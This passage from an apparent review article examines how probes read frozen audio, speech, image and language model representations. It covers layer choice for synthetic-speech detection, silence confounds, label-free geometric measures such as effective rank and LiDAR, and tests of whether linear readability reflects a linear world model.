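| SSLAM | 21.1 | 28.2 (37%) | 32.0 (57%) | 34.5 (70%) | 40.3 |
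| BEATs | 26.3 | 27.9 (16%) | 31.6 (51%) | 33.0 (64%) | 36.7 |

Mixing the layers' summary tokens helps, but much less than matching individual patches. Layer mixing may not account for all of the improvement from protobin to CGP, because CGP also adds the lowest similarities and the summary token. Even a linear probe's score depends on how researchers train it. EAT, for example, scores 21.6 here but 17.3 in the earlier benchmark.

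The learned weights show which layers the probe relies on. In EAT, they were largest around the seventh of the 12 layers, where separate linear probes also did best. Ghaffari and colleagues suspected that EAT's decoder, the small network that reconstructs hidden patches during training, was too weak, so the last layers were helping with the reconstruction. When they gave their own encoder a larger decoder, the most useful layers moved to the last three. A frozen model can therefore score poorly because the probe reads the last layer when an earlier one would work better.

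### Is the richer probe doing the work itself?

On AudioSet, a linear probe has 0.41 million trained weights and CGP has 23.5 million, so CGP's scores could reflect the probe's capacity rather than what the frozen model encodes. CGP's 30,000 features also outnumber the 20,550 training clips, so by Cover's theorem its final classifier could fit almost any labels. But the scores come from held-out clips, so memorising alone can't explain them.

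However, a probe's size does not explain its score. Ghaffari and colleagues also tested visual query tuning, which inserts learned vectors into the frozen network. It has 49 million weights on AudioSet but scored lower than both protobin and CGP on all four encoders.

For a dataset with ten classes, Rauch and colleagues list 155,000 weights for protobin and 0.6 to 3 million for the attentive probes. On AudioSet, however, their formula gives protobin about 6.8 million weights, more than any attentive probe. Their experiment with a single prototype per class is a better test because it needs only about 0.7 million. With EAT, this smaller protobin scored 29.1, while the best attentive probe scored 26.8 with more weights.

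Ghaffari and colleagues also point out that the richer probes rank the encoders much as fine-tuning does. In the table, the order is the same under protobin, CGP and fine-tuning, with BEATs last, whereas BEATs comes first under the linear probe. If a richer probe's scores came only from what the probe itself learned, there would be no reason to expect them to follow this order. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because fine-tuning adjusts even more weights and so could favour the same encoders for the same reason.

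Neither paper reports running the same probes on an untrained encoder, which would be the most direct control. If CGP gained as much over a linear probe on that encoder, the gain would come from the probe and the architecture, whereas a small gain would mean that the extra information must come from the encoder's training.

Each prototype works much like a linear probe for a single patch, since its cosine similarity is a weighted sum of the patch's scaled values. The main nonlinear step is picking the highest similarity. A sound can therefore be linearly readable in the patches but not in the vector that summarises them.

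### When the training of the probe is at fault

A readout can fail even when it uses the model's vector directly, without pooling. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) studied CLAP, a model that learns to match recordings with text descriptions and gives each clip one vector of 512 numbers. They probed for the spectral centroid, the average of a sound's frequencies, weighted by their strength. On speech, a linear probe had an R-squared below −1, but a nonlinear kernel probe reached 0.89. When they converted the same centroids from hertz to semitones, a logarithmic scale, the linear probe reached 0.75.

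Martel and colleagues conclude that the centroid generally lies on a curved surface, but on white noise their linear probe for the centroid in hertz had an R-squared below −1, which suggests that something went wrong in training. A linear probe with an offset can always score about 0 by predicting the average. The noise was varied so that its centroid ranged roughly evenly from 500 to 5,000 hertz, and over that range a straight line in the logarithm accounts for 93% of the variance in hertz. The linear probe for the logarithm had an R-squared of 0.97, so rescaling its output should give about 0.9 for the centroid in hertz.

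A likely cause of the low scores is that the target values are in the thousands, while each training update changes a weight by only about 0.001. The linear probe scored below −1 on the three smallest datasets, where it gets the fewest updates, and did better on the two largest. The kernel probe avoids this problem because it has an exact solution.

### Does a chosen layer stay the best?

A simple probe can also score poorly because it reads a layer that suits one set of recordings but not another. Research on detecting synthetic speech provides a good test of this, because detectors must constantly handle new synthesis methods. Detectors are usually scored by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects genuine speech as often as it accepts fakes, and is 50% for random guessing.

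In *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026) probed the 24 layers of XLS-R. They trained the probes on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of genuine and synthetic speech, and ranked the layers by accuracy on six test sets. They used ensembles of decision trees as probes because logistic regression had done little better than chance on data from other sources. They then trained a small classifier on the four best layers and compared it with the same classifier trained on other sets of four layers.

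| Layers | Error on development data (%) | Average error on five other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 17, 19 (selected) | 0.12 | 4.59 |
| 21 to 24 (all late) | 0.30 | 8.74 |
| 1 to 4 (all early) | 0.21 | 12.55 |
| 1, 2, 23, 24 (early and late) | 0.39 | 25.28 |

Every set of layers had an error below 0.4% on the development data, which came from the same source as the training data. Some sets failed on other data, which could not have been predicted from these scores.

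The exact layers mattered less than their approximate depth. Layers 6 and 19 alone gave an error of 4.53%, and swapping a selected layer for a neighbour changed little. The best depth depended on the encoder, as the same procedure selected layers 7 to 10 in the large WavLM but layers 14, 17, 20 and 21 in XLSR-53, an older relative of XLS-R. Pooling mattered here too. Replacing attention with a plain average raised the error from 4.59% to 5.53%.

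The 4.59% error is probably somewhat optimistic, because Beheshti and colleagues used the same five datasets to rank the layers and to test the classifier. They cite an error of 0.86% on another dataset as independent evidence, but that dataset contains the same synthesis methods as one of the five. It is more convincing that layers 6 and 19 stayed among the top four whichever dataset they left out of the ranking.

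### Layer 4 or layer 11?

Even for one encoder, studies disagree about the best layer. In the 12-layer base version of WavLM, Serrano and colleagues found layer 4 best for detecting synthetic speech, and Mallat and colleagues found layer 11. Both trained on the same corpus, ASVspoof 5, so the training data alone can't explain the difference. Serrano and colleagues tested on recordings from other sources, and the two studies also used different pooling.

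*Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) examined silence as another possible influence on such rankings. In ASVspoof 2019, genuine recordings start with a median of 0.77 seconds of silence, and synthetic ones with 0.05 seconds. A classifier given only the amount of silence at the start and end of each file reaches an error of 18.8%. A layer might therefore rank highly because it makes silence easy to read.

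Elabid and Arar trained a small network with one hidden layer on each layer of WavLM, with and without this silence. To remove the silence, they cut anything at the start or end of a file that was more than 40 decibels quieter than the file's loudest moment.

| Layer | Error with silence (%) | Error after trimming (%) | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.15 | 15.97 | 6 to 12 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 11.90 | 5 to 10 |
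| 3 | 1.61 | 8.67 | 3 to 5 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 5.99 | 2 to 3 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 5.03 | 1 to 1 |
| 6 | 2.37 | 5.26 | 4 to 2 |

Layers 7 to 12 kept their relative order, with errors roughly doubling. Of the 66 pairs of layers, 52 stayed in the same order, giving a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.58. Stricter trimming changed the ranking more and moved the best layer from 5 to 6, but it may also have removed quiet speech.

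Linear probes could read the length of the opening silence equally well from every layer, with an R-squared of about 0.74. Detectors also relied on that silence at every layer, since error rates rose by 6 to 20 percentage points when Elabid and Arar trained on untrimmed audio and trimmed only the test files. The first two layers probably fell furthest in the ranking because they contain fewer other cues that distinguish synthetic speech.

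Silence does not explain the disagreement over layers 4 and 11, at least on this data. The best layer was between 3 and 6 with or without silence trimmed. On In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures, the best layer was always 4.

Many researchers pad short recordings with zeros to a fixed length, which can also alter the vectors of the real speech. This happens in WavLM's base version because the first convolutional layer normalises over the whole file. At layer 4, the average change was 31% of the vectors' size, but it had only a small effect on error rates.

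### What does it cost to choose a layer on development data?

Hurt and Yang (2026), in *Which Layer to Trust?*, measured this effect in detecting synthetic singing. They trained a detector on each layer of two frozen speech encoders, XLS-R and the 19-layer XEUS. The development data contained the same eight synthesis methods as the training data, while the test data contained only new ones.

For XEUS, development errors at layers 3 to 12 ranged only from 1.23% to 1.65%, while test errors at the same layers ranged from 7.5% to 15.1%. Layer 8 had the lowest development error, but its test error was 2.3 percentage points higher than that of layer 10, the best layer on the test set. For XLS-R, choosing by development error led to layer 4 instead of layer 9, which raised the test error by 4.1 points. Hurt and Yang identified the best test layers from the test results themselves, which slightly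 inflates these differences, and the XLS-R result comes from only two training runs.

A learned mix of layers did not solve the problem. With XEUS, the mix had the lowest development error, 0.92%, but ranked seventh of 20 on the test data. Mixing layers did help in the AudioSet experiments, but those test clips contained the same kinds of sound as the training clips. The layer weights a probe learns from the fakes in its training data may work poorly on new fakes.

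The best layer also depended on recording conditions and on the type of fake. Under added noise and audio compression, XEUS's best layers stayed between 9 and 12. Under reverberation, its upper layers did about as well as the middle ones, while XLS-R's best layers moved down to 6 and 7. XEUS was trained partly to remove reverberation, which may explain why its upper layers still did well, but the two encoders differ in many other ways.

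On fakes from one commercial singing synthesiser, XEUS's layer 8 was slightly better than layer 10 on clean audio and 2.2 to 3.5 points better under noise. On the other fakes, layer 10 was at least as good as layer 8 at nearly every noise level. Hurt and Yang suggest choosing layers by their performance on synthesis methods absent from training, or on corrupted audio, but have not tested either approach.

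## Can geometry predict which layer or model will probe well?

Hurt and Yang can't tell why their development data led to the wrong choice of layers. The development errors may have been too low to rank the layers, or the fakes in the development data may have been too different from those in the test data. Researchers could instead choose a layer by its geometry, without labels from the target task. The same approach could help them choose between published models.

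No label-free measure can find the best layer for every task. In the HuBERT models that Tanibata and colleagues trained, pitch in hertz was easiest to read at layer 1 and phonemes at layer 9. A measure computed only from the recordings ranks the layers the same way for both tasks, so it must pick the wrong layer for at least one. Such a measure could still find layers that do fairly well on many tasks, or rule out bad ones.

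### How evenly is the variance spread?

Most label-free measures describe how evenly a layer's variance is spread over its directions. Stephenson and colleagues used one such measure, the participation ratio, for speech recognisers. If a four-dimensional layer has variances of 1, 1, 1 and 1 along its principal directions, the ratio is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)²/(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 4. If the variances are 9, 1, 0 and 0, it is (9 + 1)²/(9² + 1²) = 1.22.

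Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, used a form of effective rank. They stack the vectors into a matrix, divide each of its singular values by their sum to get *p*ᵢ, and calculate

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ).

For vectors that average to zero, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0 give *p* = 0.75 and 0.25, and an effective rank of 1.75. Taking square roots makes the strongest direction less dominant, so the effective rank is higher than the participation ratio. The exponential of matrix-based entropy, which uses the variances themselves, is 1.38. With the usual definition, effective rank is always at least as high as this exponential, but *Layer by Layer* states that it can't be higher, which this example contradicts.

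The choice of inputs seems to matter little if there are enough of them. *Unify Variables in Neural Scaling Laws for General Audio Representations* (2025) found negligible differences between RankMe values from 30,000 random training examples and from 18,887 AudioSet clips.

A representation is isotropic if it varies equally in all directions. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, score isotropy as the mean of the variances divided by their standard deviation. Variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0 give 2.5/3.77 = 0.66. When all the variances are equal, the standard deviation is zero, and only a small added constant keeps the score finite. Without that constant, a layer with *d* dimensions has

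participation ratio = *d* / (1 + 1/isotropy²).

In layers of the same width, the two measures therefore always give the same ranking.

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) uses an isotropy score that behaves very differently. For each principal direction *c*, exp(*c* · *w*) is summed over all vectors *w*, and the score is the smallest sum divided by the largest. If all the vectors lie close to one point at a distance of 32 from the origin, the score is about 10⁻¹⁴. Doubling every vector lowers it to about 10⁻²⁸, although a linear probe could compensate by halving its weights.

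*Investigating Pre-trained Audio Encoders in the Low-Resource Condition* (2023) reports average isotropy scores of 10⁻³⁰⁰ for wav2vec 2.0, 10⁻¹⁴ for WavLM and 10⁻² for Whisper, a speech recogniser. Scores this far apart suggest that the formula uses exponentials. If it does, much of the difference could come from the lengths of the vectors.

### Variance that helps and variance that doesn't

None of these measures uses the class labels. In the first section's example, two classes differ along one axis and scatter widely along a second. The participation ratio is only 1.005, but a linear probe makes almost no errors. Shrinking the second axis until both have equal variance raises the ratio to 2 without changing the lowest error a linear probe can reach. Adding random noise in every direction can also raise the ratio, while making the classes harder to separate.

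Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, point out that a linear map can change the spread of variance arbitrarily. Their measure therefore separates useful variation from noise. They make several distorted copies of each input and treat the copies as members of one class. They then compute the covariance of the class means, Σ_b, and the covariance of the copies around their means, Σ_w, and combine them as

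Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2).

LiDAR is the effective rank of this matrix, calculated from its eigenvalues. It counts the directions in which different inputs vary more than the copies of a single input do.

Suppose a layer has four directions. In two of them, the variance between recordings is 1 and the variance between copies of the same recording is 0.1. In the other two, only the copies vary, with a variance of 1. The total variances are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, so the participation ratio is almost 4. LiDAR's eigenvalues are 10, 10, 0 and 0, so LiDAR is 2, the number of directions that distinguish recordings. An invertible linear map doesn't change LiDAR, except through a small constant that Thilak and colleagues add to Σ_w.

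The choice of distortions determines what LiDAR counts as noise. If a researcher shifts the pitch of the copies, it gives little weight to directions that encode pitch, although a pitch probe needs them. LiDAR also counts any difference between recordings as useful, whether or not it helps with the target task.

### Choosing a layer within one model

*Layer by Layer* found that middle layers of language models beat the last one on text-embedding tasks, and also tested whether geometry could predict the scores. It computed seven measures for every layer, including matrix-based entropy, trajectory curvature and LiDAR, and compared them with average scores on 32 tasks. For Pythia-410M, all the measures were strongly associated with performance, especially curvature and two measures of how similarly a layer represents distorted copies of the same text.

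Pythia-410M has 24 transformer layers, and both the measures and the scores change with depth, so strong associations between them are easy to get. The test statistic, distance correlation, ranges from 0 to 1, but for 24 pairs of unrelated numbers it is typically about a third rather than 0. It also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a layer with a high or a low value of a measure is the better choice.

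In Pythia, the entropy of the tokens within a text dips in the middle layers, where task scores tend to be best, so choosing the layer with the highest entropy would be a mistake. Four of the five image transformers in the paper did not show this pattern, and their probe accuracy rose towards the last layer. The fifth, AIM, learns by predicting the next patch of an image, and like the language models it had low entropy and its best accuracy in the middle layers. A rule for choosing layers may therefore need to account for the training objective.

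Choosing the right layer can improve scores substantially for audio. *Listening at the Right Layer*, an ICML 2026 study, found that using the final layer lowered scores by at least 10 points in about half of the encoder-task pairs, with the largest losses at 24 to 38 points. A closely related paper, *Where to Read a Frozen Audio Encoder*, reports losses of the same size for seven encoders, including HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec, on everyday sounds, music and emotional speech.

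Both papers describe a selector that needs no labels. The second paper's selector normalises each layer's isotropy and participation ratio, averages the two, and picks the layer with the highest average. If its isotropy score is like Batra and colleagues' score, this amounts to picking the layer with the highest participation ratio.

In speech recognition for languages with little transcribed audio, the selector lowered the character error rate in 11 of 12 combinations of language and encoder. The average relative reduction was 17.0%. It was 23.9% for the large wav2vec 2.0 across six languages, so the average for the other six combinations was about 10%.

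This is encouraging, but the final layer is an easy baseline to beat. In wav2vec 2.0, linguistic information drops sharply near the top, and Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found that entropy collapses there too. A selector that picks layers with high spread would avoid those layers, but so would a rule that always reads the layer two-thirds of the way up. The selector would have to outperform that fixed-depth rule to show that geometry adds something.

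The link between high isotropy and good probing also has known exceptions. In encoders trained to predict discrete units or to distinguish speakers, layers with low isotropy can be the useful ones. *Where to Read a Frozen Audio Encoder* explains that the classes in these encoders differ along the few directions that the training objective emphasises. Combining the geometric score with a probe trained on a few labelled examples recovered 83% to 89% of the avoidable loss from using the last layer.

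Batra and colleagues also combine labels with geometry. Their method picks several layers one at a time, scoring each partly by how much it reduces a linear probe's remaining error. Isotropy and widely spaced class centres raise a layer's score, and overlap with layers already chosen lowers it. In the image model CLIP, the method chose middle layers, where isotropy and effective rank were highest. This match is partly a result of the scoring, since isotropy raises a layer's score.

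Geometry can also guide training. *S-JEPA* (Ioannides, Kieback and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-layer speech encoder that, like HuBERT, learns to predict clusters of its own features. The clusters come from whichever layer has the highest effective rank at the time. Midway through the second phase of training, the choice moved from layer 2 to layer 4 (counting from 0). Speech recognition stalled when the clusters kept coming from layer 2 and improved further when they came from layer 4, though Ioannides and colleagues claim only a correlation.

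### Ranking different models

The transformer layers of one model usually have the same width and come from the same training run, but published models can differ in width, depth, training data and objective. Any of these differences could affect both the geometry and the probe's score.

Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 image models trained with five self-supervised methods. Within a method, models with higher effective rank generally had better linear probe accuracy, even on datasets not used in training. High rank was necessary for good accuracy but did not guarantee it. For one method, the best model at recognising cars did not have the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues recommend using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method.

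Thilak and colleagues tested LiDAR on I-JEPA, an image model that learns to predict the vectors of hidden regions. When they varied the training settings systematically, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with probe accuracy was 0.58 for RankMe and 0.82 for LiDAR. RankMe rose to 0.75 when they computed it from the same distorted images as LiDAR, so the choice of images accounted for most of LiDAR's advantage. When they drew the settings at random, this version of RankMe had a higher correlation than LiDAR (0.90 versus 0.84).

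*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. It correlates several measures with linear probe accuracy on six datasets, across 260 image models with different architectures and objectives.

| Dataset | Effective rank | Effective rank divided by width | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
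| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | −0.14 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| Food-101 | 0.38 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.76 |
| Places-365 | 0.46 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT | 0.42 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Effective rank was at best a moderate predictor. Dividing it by width removed the positive correlations, which suggests that they mostly reflected wider models performing better. Lower intrinsic dimension correlated with higher accuracy on every dataset, but the correlation was weak for scenes (Places-365) and satellite images (EuroSAT), and its reliability also depended on the architecture and training objective.

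Training settings are another confound. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small language models and measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the last layer's vectors into token scores. The best models often had high rank, but larger batches raised the rank without reliably improving performance. The effective rank of the last layer's vectors changed little between settings and did not explain differences in performance.

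Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, reports a stronger link for 52 image classifiers. Effective dimension, the participation ratio of the last representation, had a correlation with accuracy of 0.67 on ImageNet and 0.75 on CIFAR-10 after controlling for the number of parameters. This control does not rule out depth or width as explanations. Depth had correlations of 0.61 and 0.52 respectively under the same control, and without it, depth predicted ImageNet accuracy better than effective dimension did (0.64 against 0.50).

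Yadav also argues that the link is causal, because adding noise to the last representation raised its effective dimension and lowered accuracy. But across the 52 models, higher dimension went with higher accuracy, not lower. The noise also moves points across the classifier's boundaries, which is enough to cause errors whatever happens to the dimension. In one network, noise raised the effective dimension from 9.8 to about 229 but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

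### Should the dimension be high or low?

Probes seem to do better when effective rank is high, yet also when intrinsic dimension is low. *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) found a rank correlation of about −0.8 between intrinsic dimension and linear probe performance across 33 self-supervised image models.

They estimate intrinsic dimension from the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of lines that connects all the points. If *n* points are spread over a *d*-dimensional surface, the tree's total length grows in proportion to *n*^((*d*−1)/*d*). Quadrupling the number of points doubles the length if *d* is 2 and multiplies it by about 3.5 if *d* is 10.

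The two patterns are compatible because effective rank describes the overall spread of the points, while intrinsic dimension describes their local arrangement. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but if it winds through 20 directions with equal variance, its participation ratio is 20. Similarly, 50 compact classes with widely spaced centres have a high effective rank and a low intrinsic dimension, and a linear probe can separate them easily.

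Which values are good also depends on the number of classes. Under complete neural collapse, each of *C* balanced classes shrinks to a single point, and these points vary equally in *C* − 1 directions, so the participation ratio is *C* − 1. This could explain why the link between effective dimension and accuracy changes sign in Yadav's smaller experiments, which used networks trained on the task itself. The table gives effective dimension, with accuracy in brackets.

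| Task | Value at full collapse | Most accurate model | Least accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2 classes | 1 | 1.27 (95.3%) | 4.43 (83.5%) |
| Logical relation between sentences, 3 classes | 2 | 1.89 (81.8%) | 5.21 (65.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 images, 10 classes | 9 | 4.2 (95.3%) | 1.9 (84.0%) |

In all three tasks, the more accurate model was closer to the value at full collapse, from above in the language tasks and from below in the image task. This can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-10 networks in Yadav's noise experiment were at 9 to 10 before any noise was added, yet their accuracies were only 86% to 88%.

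A geometry that helps a probe separate the classes a network was trained on may not help it separate new ones. If a network trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed each class to a single point and also mapped every new image to one of those ten points, a probe could tell apart at most ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, so its accuracy could not exceed 10%.

Chou and colleagues studied this trade-off by training networks on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and other settings. All had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They measured the geometry of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then trained linear probes on new classes, mostly from CIFAR-100. Networks whose CIFAR-10 classes had a higher effective dimension and utility did better on the new classes. In their poster, the correlation between effective dimension and accuracy on new classes ranged from 0.68 to 0.95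 within five architectures. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicted accuracy on new classes less strongly and less consistently.

Lower dimension makes the known classes easier to separate, as the GLUE formula shows, but these networks had already separated them well. Further compression mainly removed variation that could have helped separate new classes, as in the tunnel effect.

Untrained networks have very high manifold dimension but generalise poorly, so higher dimension isn't always better for new classes. Moderate compression seems best for transfer, and the sign of the correlation between dimension and transfer depends on whether the models in a study compress too little or too much. Higher dimension also did not predict better performance on corrupted images of the known classes, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

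### Old weights or new weights?

Chou and colleagues then tested their finding on 20 published architectures, each with two sets of ImageNet weights. The newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that one set would transfer better to nine other datasets if it had both higher effective dimension and higher utility than the other.

The detailed results cover 14 architectures and 126 comparisons. The older weights scored better on the geometric measures in 13 architectures, and the newer weights did in one, a Wide ResNet.

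| Rule for choosing the weights | Correct choices out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 (73%) |
| Always the older weights | 85 (67%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy | 40 (32%) |

Chou and colleagues compare geometry's 73% with 37% for ImageNet accuracy. The 37% appears to cover all 20 architectures, and the gap is even larger on the 14 that have a geometric prediction. But always picking the older weights does almost as well as geometry, with only seven fewer correct comparisons. That difference comes entirely from the Wide ResNet, where geometry was right on eight datasets and the simple rule on one.

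The result still shows that better ImageNet accuracy can come with worse transfer. It is much weaker evidence that geometry can predict which models will have this problem, because nearly all the predictions were the same. A better test would include many architectures whose newer weights transfer better than the older ones.

### What would count as a fair test?

A fair test requires choosing the measure, whether high or low values should predict better probing, and the selection rule before training a probe on the target task. Otherwise, a researcher who tries enough measures will find some that work by chance. Chou and colleagues' main comparison has 18 measures and 16 settings, or 288 correlations, and about 14 of these would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no measure predicted anything. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the effective dimension results because they are consistent.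 A separate test on the published weights also used a rule chosen beforehand.

The number of models can also be misleading, because models from the same family are not independent. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore grouped models with the same basic architecture, width and objective, and resampled whole groups to calculate uncertainty. They also corrected for the number of comparisons.

Testing a geometric measure with a second kind of probe can show whether its correlation with accuracy depends on the choice of probe. In one study, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value had a correlation of 0.33 with linear probe accuracy on CIFAR-100. With a probe that copies the label of the nearest training example, the correlation fell to 0.04. The researchers concluded that the ratio mostly reflected how their linear probe was fitted.

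When a geometric measure is used to choose a layer, the most useful result is how far the chosen layer's probe score falls below the best layer's. The measure can correlate highly with probe scores across layers mainly because it identifies a few very bad ones, which doesn't help much in choosing among the rest. The baselines should include always choosing the same depth and choosing the layer with a probe trained on a small labelled sample. A measure used to rank models should add predictive power beyond width, depth, size and training objective.

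Detecting synthetic speech would be a demanding test of a geometric rule for choosing layers, because studies disagree about the best layer even for the same encoder. The test should therefore use the same classifier throughout and several datasets. In Hurt and Yang's experiments, the rule would have to find layers with a lower test error than those chosen on labelled development data.

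## When does a probe's score mislead about the representation?

The tests in the previous section judge geometry by how well it predicts a probe's score, but the score itself can also mislead. A high score is misleading if the probe would have scored as high even if the layer had learned nothing about the property. The probe can also score low on a layer that encodes the property well if it has too little signal or data to find it.

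### Enough random features make almost anything readable

Suppose each unit in a layer computes the cosine of a random weighted sum of the input. The random weights are chosen without regard to the property of interest, but a weighted sum of enough of these cosines can approximate any smooth function of the input. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the units, so it can read the property if the property is a smooth function of the input.

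Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, apply this classical result to probing. Let *k* be the number of properties, *K* the largest value a feature can take, and *R* a measure of how complicated the properties are as functions of the input. With probability at least 1 − δ, some linear probe has a mean squared error of at most ε if the number of random features is at least

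*kK*²*R*²/(εδ).

Doubling the number of features halves this limit on the error. For a property as complicated as word identity, *R* could be enormous, so the result doesn't mean that a random network of ordinary size can recognise words.

Cover's theorem concerns fitting the labels of a limited set of points, but here the probe also predicts the property for new inputs. Held-out data and control tasks do little to guard against a misleading score in this case, because the probe hasn't memorised anything.

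### What would a linear world model look like?

Kutluozen and colleagues call a layer a linear world model of some chosen properties if those properties, combined linearly, account for most of the layer's variance. They write the layer's vector for an input *x* as

*f*(*x*) = *Wz*(*x*) + μ + ε(*x*),

where *z* contains the properties, rescaled to be uncorrelated with a variance of 1, μ is a constant vector, and ε is whatever a linear function of the properties can't explain. The variance of ε must be at most σ² times the variance of *Wz*. If σ² is 0, the layer is just a linear copy of the properties. The definition sets no cutoff for σ², so it describes a scale. It is a precise version of the claim that a property dominates a layer.

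They propose three tests. The first, reverse predictivity, fits a linear regression from the properties to the layer's vectors. The share of the vectors' variance that this regression explains is the reverse R-squared. An ordinary probe predicts the properties from the vectors and gives the forward R-squared. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated directions of equal variance, and two of them match the two properties exactly. The forward R-squared is 1, but the reverse is 0.02. The test comes from neuroscience. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), for example, predicts the activity of recorded neurons from a network's units, and the activity of the units from the neurons.

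Reverse R-squared has a ceiling, because *r* properties can't explain more variance than the *r* largest principal components do. In the example, the ceiling is also 0.02, so the two properties explain as much variance as any two could. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore report both the raw value and its share of the ceiling.

The second test, spectral concentration, checks whether the properties line up with the layer's leading directions. It scales the *r* largest principal components to equal variance and measures how much of that variance the properties explain linearly. The third test trains a probe under one set of conditions and applies it under another. Low scores on these tests rule out a linear world model, but high scores don't prove that a layer is one.

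### Three networks with the same probe score

Kutluozen and colleagues tried the tests in a simulation with two properties, each a random number between −1 and 1. A fixed set of 256 random cosines turned each pair of numbers into an input, and a small ReLU network turned the input into a layer of up to 1,024 units. They trained some networks together with a linear readout that output the two numbers, and left others with random weights. They trained some of the first group with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. For the transfer test, they fitted the probe on pairs near (0, 0) and tested it on pairs further out. The table gives the results at width 1,024.

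| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

An ordinary probe can't distinguish these networks, because the forward R-squared was already close to 1 with random weights at a width of about 100. Reverse predictivity separates all three, but at this width the other two tests only partly distinguish random from trained networks. The random network's score of 0.2 may come from its input, since a linear function of the two numbers explains about 25% of the input's variance.

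As with narrow margins, a readout needs large weights to use a low-variance direction, so weight decay favours networks that put the properties in high-variance directions. With weight decay, the two leading components held 99.57% of the variance, compared with about 25% in the random network. But the researchers applied weight decay to every weight in the network, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the readout.

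### Six vision models

To test real models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, one underwater and one in the American West. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and the properties are their 12 position coordinates. The table compares six pretrained vision transformers with untrained copies, with the pretrained value first in each cell. The last column is the correlation between true and predicted positions when a probe trained on one style is tested on the other.

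| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
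| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Pretraining clearly matters, since reverse R-squared is seven to eleven times higher in the pretrained models than in their untrained copies. But the positions take up only about a third of the variance they could, so none of the models is close to a linear world model of the positions. Probes read the positions from the larger DINOv3 models at least as well as from the small one, even though the positions account for a smaller share of the larger models' variance. This is reasonable for a general-purpose model, which has much else to represent.

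In these scenes, good linear readability of position is weak evidence of learning, because raw pixels score higher on both measures than any model in the table. A linear probe on the pixels of images shrunk to 32 by 32 had a forward R-squared of 0.995, and the positions reached 42% of their ceiling. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, even had a slightly higher forward R-squared with random weights (0.95) than after pretraining (0.93), although the random version ran with uncalibrated normalisation settings.

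Reverse predictivity can also be higher for an untrained network than for a pretrained one. On 3D Shapes, a set of pictures of single objects against plain backgrounds, the base DINOv3 had a forward R-squared of 0.96 with or without pretraining. Its reverse R-squared was 0.11 with pretraining and 0.67 without. Simple properties such as colour and size explain 84% of the pixel variance in these pictures, so a random network whose representation stays close to its input scores well. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, the pretrained models again scored higher, reaching 28% to 36% of the ceiling, compared with 7% to 11% for the untrained models.

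### A faithful code that fails the tests

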